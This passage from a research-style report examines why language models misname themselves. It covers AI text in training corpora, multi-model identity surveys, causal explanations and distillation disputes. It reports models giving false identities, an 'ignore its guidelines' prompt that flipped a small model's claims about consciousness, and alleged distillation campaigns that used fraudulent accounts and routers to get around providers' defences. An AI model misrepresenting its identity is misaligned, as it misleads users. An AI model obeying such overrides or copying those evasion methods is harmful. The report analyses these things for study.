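| After adding other sources, read twice | 5.7% | 9.7% | 15.0% |

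Only p was measured. The other values are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on two of them. Using only recent snapshots would double every figure in the last row. A strict filter could put q well outside the range from 0.5 to 2, since filters like FineWeb-Edu's discard more than nine tenths of the text. The 20-fold increase in *Gaperon* can't happen here, though, because when text already makes up 29 percent of a corpus, its share can grow at most 3.4-fold before it reaches 100 percent.

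The formula also counts every word on an affected page as AI-generated, although a person may have written part of the page. That makes the results somewhat too high.

### Marker phrases in real corpora

Researchers with access to the corpus can look for AI-generated text directly. Hugging Face did this with a crude method that needs little compute, counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, among them "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note", in each snapshot used to build FineWeb. Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant up to the 2023-14 snapshot, which dates from about four months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

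The count shows that the text changed, but it can't be used to calculate what share is AI-generated. People also write "delve" and "dive into", and many chatbot answers contain none of the seven phrases, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Ordinary drift in English is an unlikely cause of the change, because the count was flat before 2023.

The team had trained 192 small models, two for each snapshot, and some of the newest snapshots produced unusually good ones. It looked for these phrases because AI-generated text was one possible reason. The team could not confirm this from the phrase count, but it concluded that such text did not seem to do drastic harm. It warned that the results might be different for much longer training runs.

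Šekrst counted phrases that are harder to confuse with human writing because they are an assistant's statements about itself. She searched two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma v1.7, and OLMo 2's two post-training mixtures, one for fine-tuning and one for preference training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Dolma v1.7 stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, which is similar but not identical. The fine-tuning mixture is a version of Tülu 3's, and the preference mixture contains paired answers. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

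| Phrase | The Pile (383 billion tokens) | Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion) | Fine-tuning mixture (0.65 billion) | Preference mixture (0.53 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
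| "I don't have time" | 225.9 | 366.4 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in all of Dolma and 1,737 times in the fine-tuning mixture, although Dolma has about 4,000 times as many tokens. The figures for the preference mixture include both the better and the worse answer in each pair, so we can't tell from them whether the developers rewarded the phrase. "I don't have time" is a control, an ordinary human complaint that becomes rarer in the post-training data. The choice of phrase matters because people wrote "I don't have feelings" hundreds of times in the Pile with no chatbot involved.

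If chatbot text in Dolma used "as an AI language model" as often as the fine-tuning dialogues do, those 742 occurrences would correspond to about 280 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the corpus. The real share is almost certainly higher, because assistants use the phrase mainly when they decline a request or talk about themselves, and anyone who publishes a chatbot's article will normally delete it. The estimate still suggests that little of Dolma is unedited assistant dialogue.

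Šekrst also counted phrases that report a chatbot's words, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". They occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, but only once across the two post-training mixtures. Pretraining text includes stories and articles about talking AIs, while post-training text is mostly an assistant speaking for itself, which matters for what a model later calls itself.

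Neither Hugging Face's count nor Šekrst's covers a corpus with web pages from 2025 or 2026, when AI-generated text spread fastest.

### DeepSeek's account of its data

DeepSeek has said that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI models. Developers of leading models rarely say anything this specific about scraped AI-generated text. DeepSeek gave no number, but even a tiny share would be a lot of text. If OpenAI models had written 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3-Base would have been trained on 14.8 billion tokens of their output, more than 20 times the size of OLMo 2's whole fine-tuning mixture.

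DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, but nobody outside the company can check this because it has not released the data. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used most, or what its web crawler is called. Its assessors note that DeepSeek doesn't say whether the e-books came from its own crawling or from existing datasets. DeepSeek also says, in a more general statement, that it licenses proprietary data from other firms, and it is not clear how that fits with its claim about V3-Base.

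The account is still plausible. A company with something to hide would gain little by volunteering that its corpus held a rival's answers, except perhaps an innocent explanation for similarities others had already noticed. Any large crawl from 2023 or 2024 would have picked up some ChatGPT output. Outsiders can't judge the amount, or whether the filters happened to favour such text.

### Synthetic data that developers add on purpose

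The amounts of synthetic data that developers report are often larger than what accidental scraping is likely to bring in. The 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large equal more than half of the first FineWeb release. The 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, would be a substantial part of most training mixes. Synthetic questions and answers alone made up 15.8 percent of K2-V2's pretraining mix, slightly above the highest result in the illustrative calculation.

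Developers have several reasons to do this besides a shortage of good web text. One is that chat is one of the main uses of language models, but only 2.7 percent of web data is conversational, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025). In the paper's tests, rewriting pages as dialogues improved results, but the gain levelled off quickly as the conversational share rose.

It also matters whose model wrote the text. A developer's new model is usually more similar to the developer's own earlier models than to a rival's, because they tend to share much of their training data, design and development methods. Text from those earlier models is therefore better evidence of how the new model is likely to write. DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme case. Some of the few thousand examples that started its training were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up, and both models were trained from the same base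 model. The OpenAI answers in the web pages used to train V3-Base came from a much less similar model.

In many pipelines, the synthetic text comes from another developer's model. Openly available models wrote the solutions for K2-V2's mid-training problems, and Mixtral wrote the examples of good text used to train GneissWeb's classifier. *BeyondWeb* suggests why developers don't insist on using their own models. It reports that the benefits of rewritten text were largely the same across families of rewriting models, and that a better model did not reliably produce better training data. If that holds generally, a developer can choose the model by price and licence.

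An earlier model can also influence its successor's corpus without writing any of it. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the text-quality classifiers that selected data for Llama 3, according to the Llama 3 announcement quoted by Hugging Face. Even if people wrote all the selected text, Llama 2 affected which text Llama 3 was trained on.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a progressive loss of the ability to represent low-probability events, and lists countermeasures such as more varied prompts, detectors that help select more human-like text, and checks that remove errors. Collapse remains a concern when synthetic text is reused heavily and carelessly, but developers now add trillions of tokens of it because carefully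 made synthetic text improves their models, usually when mixed with a good deal of human writing. Collapse concerns how well a model still predicts rare human text, so a model could collapse or avoid collapse without learning anything about itself.

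## How often do models claim to be another company's chatbot?

A few models often claim to be another company's chatbot, but most rarely or never do. Users found the first cases in 2023, and researchers began counting them in 2024.

### Cases from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, appeared to accept in an answer to users that OpenAI had developed it. When a user asked for details of Spark's API (the interface through which programmers use a model), its reply included a link to OpenAI's developer pages. Some people suspected that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT. According to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, iFlytek denied this and attributed the resemblance to training datasets that many developers share, some of which contain OpenAI links. In the paper's 2024 tests, Spark answered every question about its identity with the same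 short statement, which gave the correct name and maker. The uniform wording suggests that iFlytek had trained Spark to give a fixed reply or added a rule that triggers one.

In December 2023, an X user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refusing a request because of OpenAI's use case policy. The Hindu reports that other users then asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked up some of them. In his full statement, which the Daily Dot printed, he said that xAI had used no OpenAI code and that future versions of Grok would not have the problem. He also called the problem very rare but gave no figure. This is a borderline case of misidentification, because in the screenshot Grok applied OpenAI's rules as if they were its own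 but did not call itself ChatGPT.

At around the same time, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. Users noticed this on Poe, an app that offers chatbots from many companies. 21CTO's *Why Did Google’s Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu’s Model in Chinese Chats?* describes a post by a Weibo user who got this answer, along with the name of Baidu's founder, at the start of a conversation. Poe could have caused the error by adding its own text to the conversation, but the article says the same thing happened on Vertex AI, Google's own platform for developers.

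Another user asked Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it. Bard answered yes, then answered no when asked whether Google had. It gave the same answers when the user switched to English. The first question was leading, but a chatbot that agreed with every suggestion would also have answered yes about Google. However, the first answer was already part of the conversation, so Bard may have given the later ones only to stay consistent with it. Google does not seem to have explained either case publicly.

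DeepSeek's V3 drew far more attention a year later. Neowin quotes a reply in which V3 called itself ChatGPT and said it was based on GPT-4. It also quotes the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who repeated the question on 27 December 2024 and got ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. With only eight answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. According to EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, V3 repeatedly identified itself as the GPT-4 released in 2023, and when users asked how to use DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. Neowin's report includes no comment from DeepSeek, which later made a statement about OpenAI answers in its web data.

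Models from two companies misnamed themselves in early 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese about its identity, called itself ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another.

*Spartacus* asked 208 users of language models why they thought a model would claim to be another company's chatbot. About 36 percent chose false identity information in the training data, 34 percent an error in the model's design or operation, and 30 percent plagiarism.

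### Three surveys

Screenshots show that a model can give a false name, but not how often, because people don't post screenshots of correct answers. Three surveys tested many models with the same questions.

| Survey | Models | Questions | Answers per model | Models with at least one hit | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* | 27 | 77, ending at the first hit | Up to 77 | 7 (25.93%) | Not measured |
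| March 2026 | 102 | 32, in English and Chinese | 56 | 36 or 38 (35% or 37%) | Reported for single models |
| Later in 2026 | 190 | 8, in 8 languages, 5 times each | 320 | About 60% | About 8% |

The 2024 survey is mainly of historical interest. The team collected questions from the internet, had a language model rewrite them in many forms, and posed them to 27 models. Models from English-speaking countries got questions in Chinese, and Chinese models got questions in English. A second language model checked each reply for six kinds of "identity confusion", and the team stopped testing a model after its first confused reply. A model that failed on the first question counts the same as one that failed on the seventieth, so the survey can't show how often any model goes wrong.

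Its definition also covers more than misidentification, since two of the six kinds are false claims about the model's abilities and vague or inaccurate descriptions of itself. Naming the wrong creator was the most common kind, at 63.13 percent of cases, and there were almost no wrong model names. It isn't clear what that percentage counts. Testing stopped at each model's first hit, so seven models would yield seven cases, and no fraction of seven comes to 63.13 percent. The paper also counts two of 12 proprietary models as affected in its text but three of 12 in a table. Neowin wrongly reported that about 25 percent of *proprietary* models have the problem.

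The sample of 27 includes three sizes of GPT-2 (an OpenAI base model from 2019), three versions of Spark and four variants of Meta's Llama 2. One more affected model would have raised the result by nearly four percentage points, so the figure supports only the claim that about a quarter of a mixed group of 2023-era models were affected.

The March 2026 survey queried 102 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. Each model got questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, as well as greetings such as "hello", with no system prompt. Some questions were repeated, for a total of about 5,700 requests. A program then searched the answers, and any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, for the names of other models and companies. The write-up gives the number of models that misnamed themselves as 36 in one place and 38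 in another. The figure of 38 is consistent with its statement that the other 64 always gave their official name.

Five models stood out for giving a false identity: DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale in 77 percent of its answers, Kimi K2.5 in 39 percent, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash in 27 percent, Inception's Mercury 2 in 23 percent, and DeepSeek V3 in 16 percent. V3's figure is well below the five out of eight that Beyer found, but his sample was tiny and he asked different questions.

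The larger survey covered 190 models, 180 through OpenRouter and ten that the researcher ran directly. The researcher asked short questions such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself" in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, again with no system prompt. Asking each question five times made sense because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets a model's answer vary between attempts. The researcher used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the name and maker given in each answer.

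An answer counted as false if the name did not match the model's official family. GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3.5, which users reported in 2023, would therefore not count as false. If a company fine-tuned a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, and renamed it, an answer of "Qwen" would count as false, although it is partly right.

### "At least once" and "share of answers"

In the larger survey, 60 percent of models gave a false name at least once in 320 answers, and 8 percent of the answers from all models contained one.

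If a model gives a false name with probability q each time it is asked, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false name in n answers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for Beyer's eight answers and for the 56 and 320 answers per model in the two surveys of 2026.

| False names per answer | Chance of at least one in 8 answers | in 56 answers | in 320 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
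| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| 0.3% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 61.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 43.0% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 94.3% | over 99.9% |

A model that misnames itself in three of every thousand answers will probably make no mistakes in the March survey and at least one in the larger survey. The rise from about 36 to 60 percent between the two is therefore no evidence that models got worse at giving their names. Real mistakes cluster on particular questions and languages, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance of catching a model with a given average error rate, but asking more questions still catches more models.

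The count of models is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. If GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged a false name in 0.3 percent of correct answers, then by the same formula about 62 percent of models that never misnamed themselves would still be listed. The same error rate would move the 8 percent figure by only about 0.3 points. Judge error can't explain the whole result, because the survey's published examples include plenty of unmistakable false names. But if a model has only one or two recorded false names, someone would have to read the answers to confirm them.

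Most of the false names come from a minority of models. The median model misnamed itself in under 1 percent of its answers, or at most three out of 320, so the 95 models in the lower half gave at most 285 false names in total. Eight percent of all 60,800 answers, or about 4,900, contained a false name. At least 94 percent of those came from the upper half, where the average rate was about 15 percent. Some models in the upper half misnamed themselves in a few percent of their answers, and others in most of them.

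The surveys measure what a model answers when nothing in the conversation tells it who it is. This is more useful for learning what training did to the model than the chance that an ordinary user will see a false name. Neither figure estimates that chance, because the surveys leave out the usual system prompt and give an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

### The language of the question

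In the larger survey, false names were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Some models misnamed themselves only in certain languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only when the question was in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never misnamed themselves in Chinese. In the March survey, several models misnamed themselves only on the Chinese questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models from the French company Mistral, and some Qwen models.

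An average over languages can hide a problem like this. Each language supplied 40 of a model's 320 answers. Three false names in 320 answers is a rate of 0.9 percent, but if all three were in Chinese, a Chinese-speaking user would get a false name 7.5 percent of the time. A model that always misnamed itself in one language and never in the others would have an overall rate of 12.5 percent. English-only tests can miss such cases, so developers who test mostly in English may not know they exist.

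The false name sometimes matches the language of the conversation, but not reliably. When asked in Chinese which company had developed it, one Claude model said it was Qwen from Alibaba Cloud. But in Japanese, a Google model gave its name as GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model gave its name as Gemini, and a Mistral model said people called it Bing. In Russian, one Claude model called itself DeepSeek-V3 and a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT. When a user asked an OpenAI model in French what to call it, it suggested Google Assistant.

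### Stable and scattered false names

Two models can have the same rate of false names even though one may give the same wrong name every time and the other a different one at each attempt. The larger survey measured this consistency as the most frequent false name's share of all the false names a model gave.

For three versions of Kimi (K2, K2-0905 and K2.5), between 95 and 100 percent of the false names were Claude. When the instruction-tuned versions of Ai2's OLMo misnamed themselves, they gave the name ChatGPT with similar consistency. The little-known Perceptron Mk1 gave a false name in 88 percent of its answers, but these names covered more than a dozen identities, and the most frequent one accounted for less than half. Kimi seems to have learned one particular wrong identity, whereas Perceptron Mk1 seems not to have learned any and produces some plausible chatbot name each time, much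 as a base model would.

Across all models, most false names were ChatGPT or Claude. Models from the same family tended to make the same mistakes. For instance, those in Nvidia's Nemotron family mostly claimed to be Qwen or ChatGPT. Random errors would not overlap this much within a family, so the cause is probably something its models share, such as training data.

This measure only works for models with many false names. A model with one false name scores 100 percent by definition, and with two or three the score is mostly luck. At least half of the 190 models had three or fewer, so for most of them the survey can't distinguish a weak but definite wrong identity from an occasional random error.

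### Asking "Are you Claude?"

Unlike an open question such as "Who are you?", a leading question supplies a name, and chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. This tendency may partly explain why Bard said yes when asked about Baidu.

The larger survey tested for it with a separate set of questions of the form "Are you X?", in English and Chinese. X was either one of ten real names (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Grok, Kimi, Mistral and Doubao), excluding the model's own family, or one of three invented names (Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt). No models with the invented names exist, so a yes to one can only come from a general readiness to agree. If a model says yes to "Are you Claude?" in 30 percent of trials and to "Are you Cobalt?" in 25 percent, its yes to Claude is very weak evidence that the name matters. If the rate is still 30 percent for Claude but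 zero for Cobalt, the name itself must be making the difference.

Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. A model could reject an invented name like "Cobalt" merely because it has never come across a chatbot with that name. But Llama is one of the best-known model families, so the models' rejection of it shows that they are selective even among familiar, real names.

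Oddly, Qwen comes first here, although ChatGPT and Claude dominate the answers to open questions. This may be partly because half of the leading questions were in Chinese, compared with an eighth of the open ones. Models may also say yes to a name that they would be unlikely to produce on their own. In either case, a yes to a leading question is weaker evidence than a name the model gave unprompted, and many screenshots online do not show which kind of question the model was answering.

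### Hidden prompts and filters

The company that hosts a model can change what the model calls itself without the user knowing. OpenRouter often offers the same model from several hosting companies, some of which add a hidden system prompt. A prompt that gives the model its correct name can mask a false identity that training produced, while one that gives it another name can create a false identity.

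Both 2026 surveys checked for hidden text by counting tokens, using the totals that providers report. In the larger survey, the message "hi" should have come to at most ten tokens, including chat-format markers. A higher count meant that the provider had inserted something. The larger survey used one clean provider for each model and blocked OpenRouter from switching to another. Of the 238 models on offer, 180 had a provider that passed. The March survey dropped 25 models, including Grok 4, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and several models from the Chinese company MiniMax, because all of their providers failed.

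The models that the March survey excluded may well differ from the rest. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), an adversarial test of 16 models, found direct false identity claims in 0 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the model. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the excluded models, had the highest rate.

Counting tokens can't detect a provider that runs a compressed version of the model, which might behave slightly differently. To see how much the provider matters, the larger survey tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through several clean providers. Each model misnamed itself about equally often through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic through OpenRouter, and Amazon's Bedrock. On Google's Vertex AI, Opus 4.8 misnamed itself more often, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 misnamed itself less often there, but that difference was small enough to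 be chance. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, Vertex does not seem to make Claude models misname themselves more often in general. The cause of the Opus result is unknown.

A token count also can't reveal a filter on the model's output. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, ran into one when it started using Gemini Pro to summarise articles. Its *Generative AI Experiments* reports that the API stopped with an unexplained error whenever the prompt or the reply contained "OpenAI" or "GPT". "Baidu", "Ernie" (the English name for Wenxin) and "Microsoft" had the same effect, but "Anthropic", "Claude" and "LLaMA" did not. In one test, a description of the image generator DALL-E stopped just before the name of its developer, OpenAI.

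With such a filter in place, Gemini Pro could not have told anyone in English that it was Ernie from Baidu. Researchers surveying the model would have recorded a failed request instead of a false name. GDELT did not suggest that Google built the filter to stop this, and its tests do not show whether the filter also caught the Chinese spelling of Baidu. But the case shows that a low rate of false names through a company's API can come from software around the model, so failed requests in a survey are worth checking before discarding them.

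## Why does a model give the wrong name?

When nothing in the conversation suggests the name ChatGPT, a different model calls itself that only if training failed to make its own name the most likely answer and made ChatGPT the most likely answer instead. Most explanations address only one of these failures, so several can be true of the same model.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that models learn the wrong name from scraped text. A pretraining corpus from 2023 or later contains pasted chatbot conversations and a lot of writing about chatbots. In English, that chatbot is probably ChatGPT more often than any other. Unless post-training changes this, "ChatGPT" is the most likely continuation after a user asks an assistant for its name. If this explanation is right, the false name should vary by language, because Chinese or Russian pages feature other chatbots. Models from unrelated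 companies should also often share a false name, since they train on much of the same web text.

If a developer distills Claude by fine-tuning another model on its answers, and some of those answers say "I'm Claude", the student learns to give that name too. A name learned this way should be stable and mostly the same in every language, and the base model should not give it by default. But a developer can delete every answer that contains the word "Claude", so a distilled model won't necessarily give a false name.

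Another possible cause is that post-training taught the right name too weakly, or only in a few languages and phrasings. The model would then give its own name where the developer supplied examples and fail elsewhere. This would explain why the model doesn't give the right name, but not why it gives a particular wrong one.

Or the model may have no settled identity, in which case it produces some plausible chatbot name each time and the names scatter.

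| Explanation | Repeated answers | Different languages | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped text | Mostly one name within a language | Name follows the chatbots common in that language | Supplies the false name when a prompt sets up a chatbot | Web pages with chatbot conversations, or about chatbots |
| Distillation | One name, the teacher's | Mostly the same name | No strong preference for the teacher's name | Teacher's answers in post-training |
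| Weak or narrow naming | Right in some settings, wrong in others | Right where the developer gave examples | No prediction, since naming comes later | Few identity examples, or few languages |
| Guessing | Many names | No clear pattern | Name varies with the prompt | No name dominates |

Some of the models in the 2026 surveys fit one explanation well. Perceptron Mk1 appears to be guessing, since it gave over a dozen false names. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models never misnamed themselves in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish, as we would expect from narrow naming if Alibaba wrote few identity examples in those languages. Kimi fits distillation best, because Claude was nearly its only false name across three versions.

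Scraped text and weak naming can easily combine. A network gives each possible token a score, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(own name) / P(ChatGPT) = e^(s_own − s_ChatGPT)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model given the start of an assistant's reply assigns "ChatGPT" a probability of 20 percent and the new model's own name 0.01 percent, because the name hardly existed when the developer collected the corpus. ChatGPT is then 2,000 times as likely as the right name. If the English identity examples raise the score of the right name by 12 relative to ChatGPT, they multiply its odds by e¹², or about 163,000, which makes it about 81 times as likely as ChatGPT. If the effect is only half as strong in Korean, the score rises by 6 and the odds by a factor of about 400, so ChatGPT is still about 5 times as likely as the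 right name. A model can therefore be reliable in English and usually wrong in Korean, even if no Korean dialogue in its post-training data mentions ChatGPT.

### Evidence from each training stage

The surveys mostly tested finished assistants, so they can't show when a false name appeared. The closest evidence comes from Šekrst, who followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through four trillion tokens of pretraining and then each stage of post-training. She didn't ask the model its name, but in one test she gave it the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and recorded the probabilities of six possible next words. An assistant in ChatGPT's early style would continue with "feelings".

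During pretraining, the probability of "feelings" stayed between 0.06 and 2 percent after the first billion tokens. By the end, "access" had nearly all the probability. Šekrst attributes this to how much more often people write "I don't have access" than "I don't have feelings" in ordinary English. Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then made "feelings" nearly 200 times as probable.

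| OLMo 2, one billion parameters | End of pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.13% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Probability of "access" | 96.3% | 24.2% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Continuations with a first-person statement of being an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

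The OLMo 2 base model did not learn the chatbot's standard phrases from the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining corpus, though Šekrst had predicted that it would. Its curve stayed as flat as that of Pythia-410M, whose corpus has hardly any such transcripts. So, at least in small models, scraped chatbot text alone does not make a network speak as a chatbot.

A model may get the wrong name from pretraining even if it starts using that name only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the model to speak as a chatbot rather than write about chatbots, and whatever the dialogues don't specify about that character can still come from pretraining. The model could therefore call itself ChatGPT even if none of its fine-tuning dialogues contains the word. So if a base model doesn't say "I am ChatGPT" when asked, that is poor evidence that the fine-tuned model was distilled from ChatGPT. A more informative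 test would be to have the base model continue a transcript with an unnamed assistant and see which name it fills in.

Her results are limited evidence about false names, for two reasons. She measured general statements about being an AI and having feelings, but no brand names. Where a sentence could continue with "feelings", it could also continue with common words like "access", whereas the alternatives to "ChatGPT" are mainly other names, and a base model could strongly favour one. The models are also tiny, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and she tested the post-training stages only on the one-billion-parameter OLMo. Larger networks learn rarer patterns and make more use of context, so a large base model might readily give a chatbot's name.

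Her results do make narrow naming more plausible, because the self-description learned in post-training was easy to override with a different prompt. The released assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the same instruction had produced only 3 such claims, so the later training stages made the claim more common under that instruction while suppressing it under the plain question. Asked for a diary entry as itself, the assistant described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. A model that has learned to give its name after "Who are you?" might just as easily give the wrong one after "hi", or after the same question in Japanese.

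Removing the hidden markers that separate the speakers' turns cut first-person statements of being an AI from 33.8 to 5.2 percent, close to the base model's rate. Researchers could run the same test on a model that gives the wrong name. If the wrong name disappeared, it would probably be part of the trained assistant role. If it remained, pretraining would be the more likely source.

### Two open models

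OLMo and Tülu 3 are the clearest cases because Ai2 publishes their training data.

When the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo give the wrong name, it is almost always ChatGPT. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dialogues include answers from OpenAI models, a form of distillation that its developers disclose, so it would be correct to infer from the false name that OLMo had trained on OpenAI's output.

Even in OLMo's case, those answers may not have caused the false name. OLMo's pretraining data also contains chatbot text, and an assistant only weakly taught its own name might have called itself ChatGPT anyway. A researcher could find out by removing the OpenAI-written answers, repeating the fine-tuning and asking the new model for its name. Outside researchers could run this test on OLMo, but only the developers could run it on Kimi or Claude.

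Tülu 3 makes the opposite mistake and sometimes says that its own maker, Ai2, built other companies' models. *Chunky Post-Training* traces this to the 220 identity prompts among the 940,000 prompts in the model's fine-tuning data. The tracing tool uses a language model to write short descriptions of every training prompt and answer. For a faulty answer, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts the kinds of prompt those answers came from. For answers that credit Ai2 with building an AI model, the top match was prompts that ask who created an AI model, with 212 hits.

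Tülu 3 is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data runs to December 2023. Anthropic announced Claude in March of that year, so the base model was probably trained on text that named Claude's maker, and missing information is unlikely to explain the mistake. The identity examples taught something like "if someone asks who made an AI, answer Ai2", and none of them showed when that rule doesn't apply.

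The data match the behaviour, but the team did not retrain Tülu 3 without the 220 prompts to confirm that they caused it. It did run that kind of experiment on a similar fault. After training on about 250 examples that rejected the false premises of questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of those examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the fault less common. The same approach might work for names, for instance by adding dialogues in which a user asks who made Claude and the assistant answers Anthropic.

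Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. *Chunky Post-Training* tracked several other quirks of Tülu 3 through preference training and reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weakened, but they generally persisted. They also appeared in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions. None of these quirks concerned identity, but they suggest that a small set of fine-tuning examples can have lasting effects in models much larger than Šekrst's.

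The 220 prompts make up 0.023 percent of the fine-tuning data. If so few examples can teach a model who made it, a similar number of stray answers saying "I was made by OpenAI" might teach it the wrong maker. A false name therefore doesn't indicate how much of another model's output the developer used.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), the memo accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American companies' work, with new methods for getting around OpenAI's defences. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reaching its models through third-party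 routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
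|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Moonshot's alleged total is about 3.6 times the number of prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases from other firms that had seen the same actors. The metadata allegedly matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training.

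Outsiders cannot inspect these records. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. But the claims are specific, and a false one would embarrass the accuser if the records came out in court. Neither company's public case relies on what the Chinese models call themselves.

The News reports that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had officially responded when Free Press Journal published *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies*.

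DeepSeek had already denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1 and deliberately including OpenAI answers in the final phase of pretraining. Its statement about pretraining does not cover post-training, where distillation normally happens, and Stanford CRFM's assessors note that DeepSeek has not fully disclosed how it acquired the data used between V3 and R1. Mahmood nevertheless states as fact, in written testimony to the same House committee, that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack.

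The dispute widened in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot had not responded at the time. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese ministry rejects the claim that Chinese companies have distilled American models and argues that distillation is common in both countries. These statements are compatible because companies routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic points out. But the ministry's blanket denial is weak evidence about what Moonshot did.

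### What a false name proves

A false name is evidence of distillation to the extent that it is more common among distilled models than among others. In Bayesian terms,

odds after seeing the name = odds before · P(name if distilled) / P(name if not distilled)

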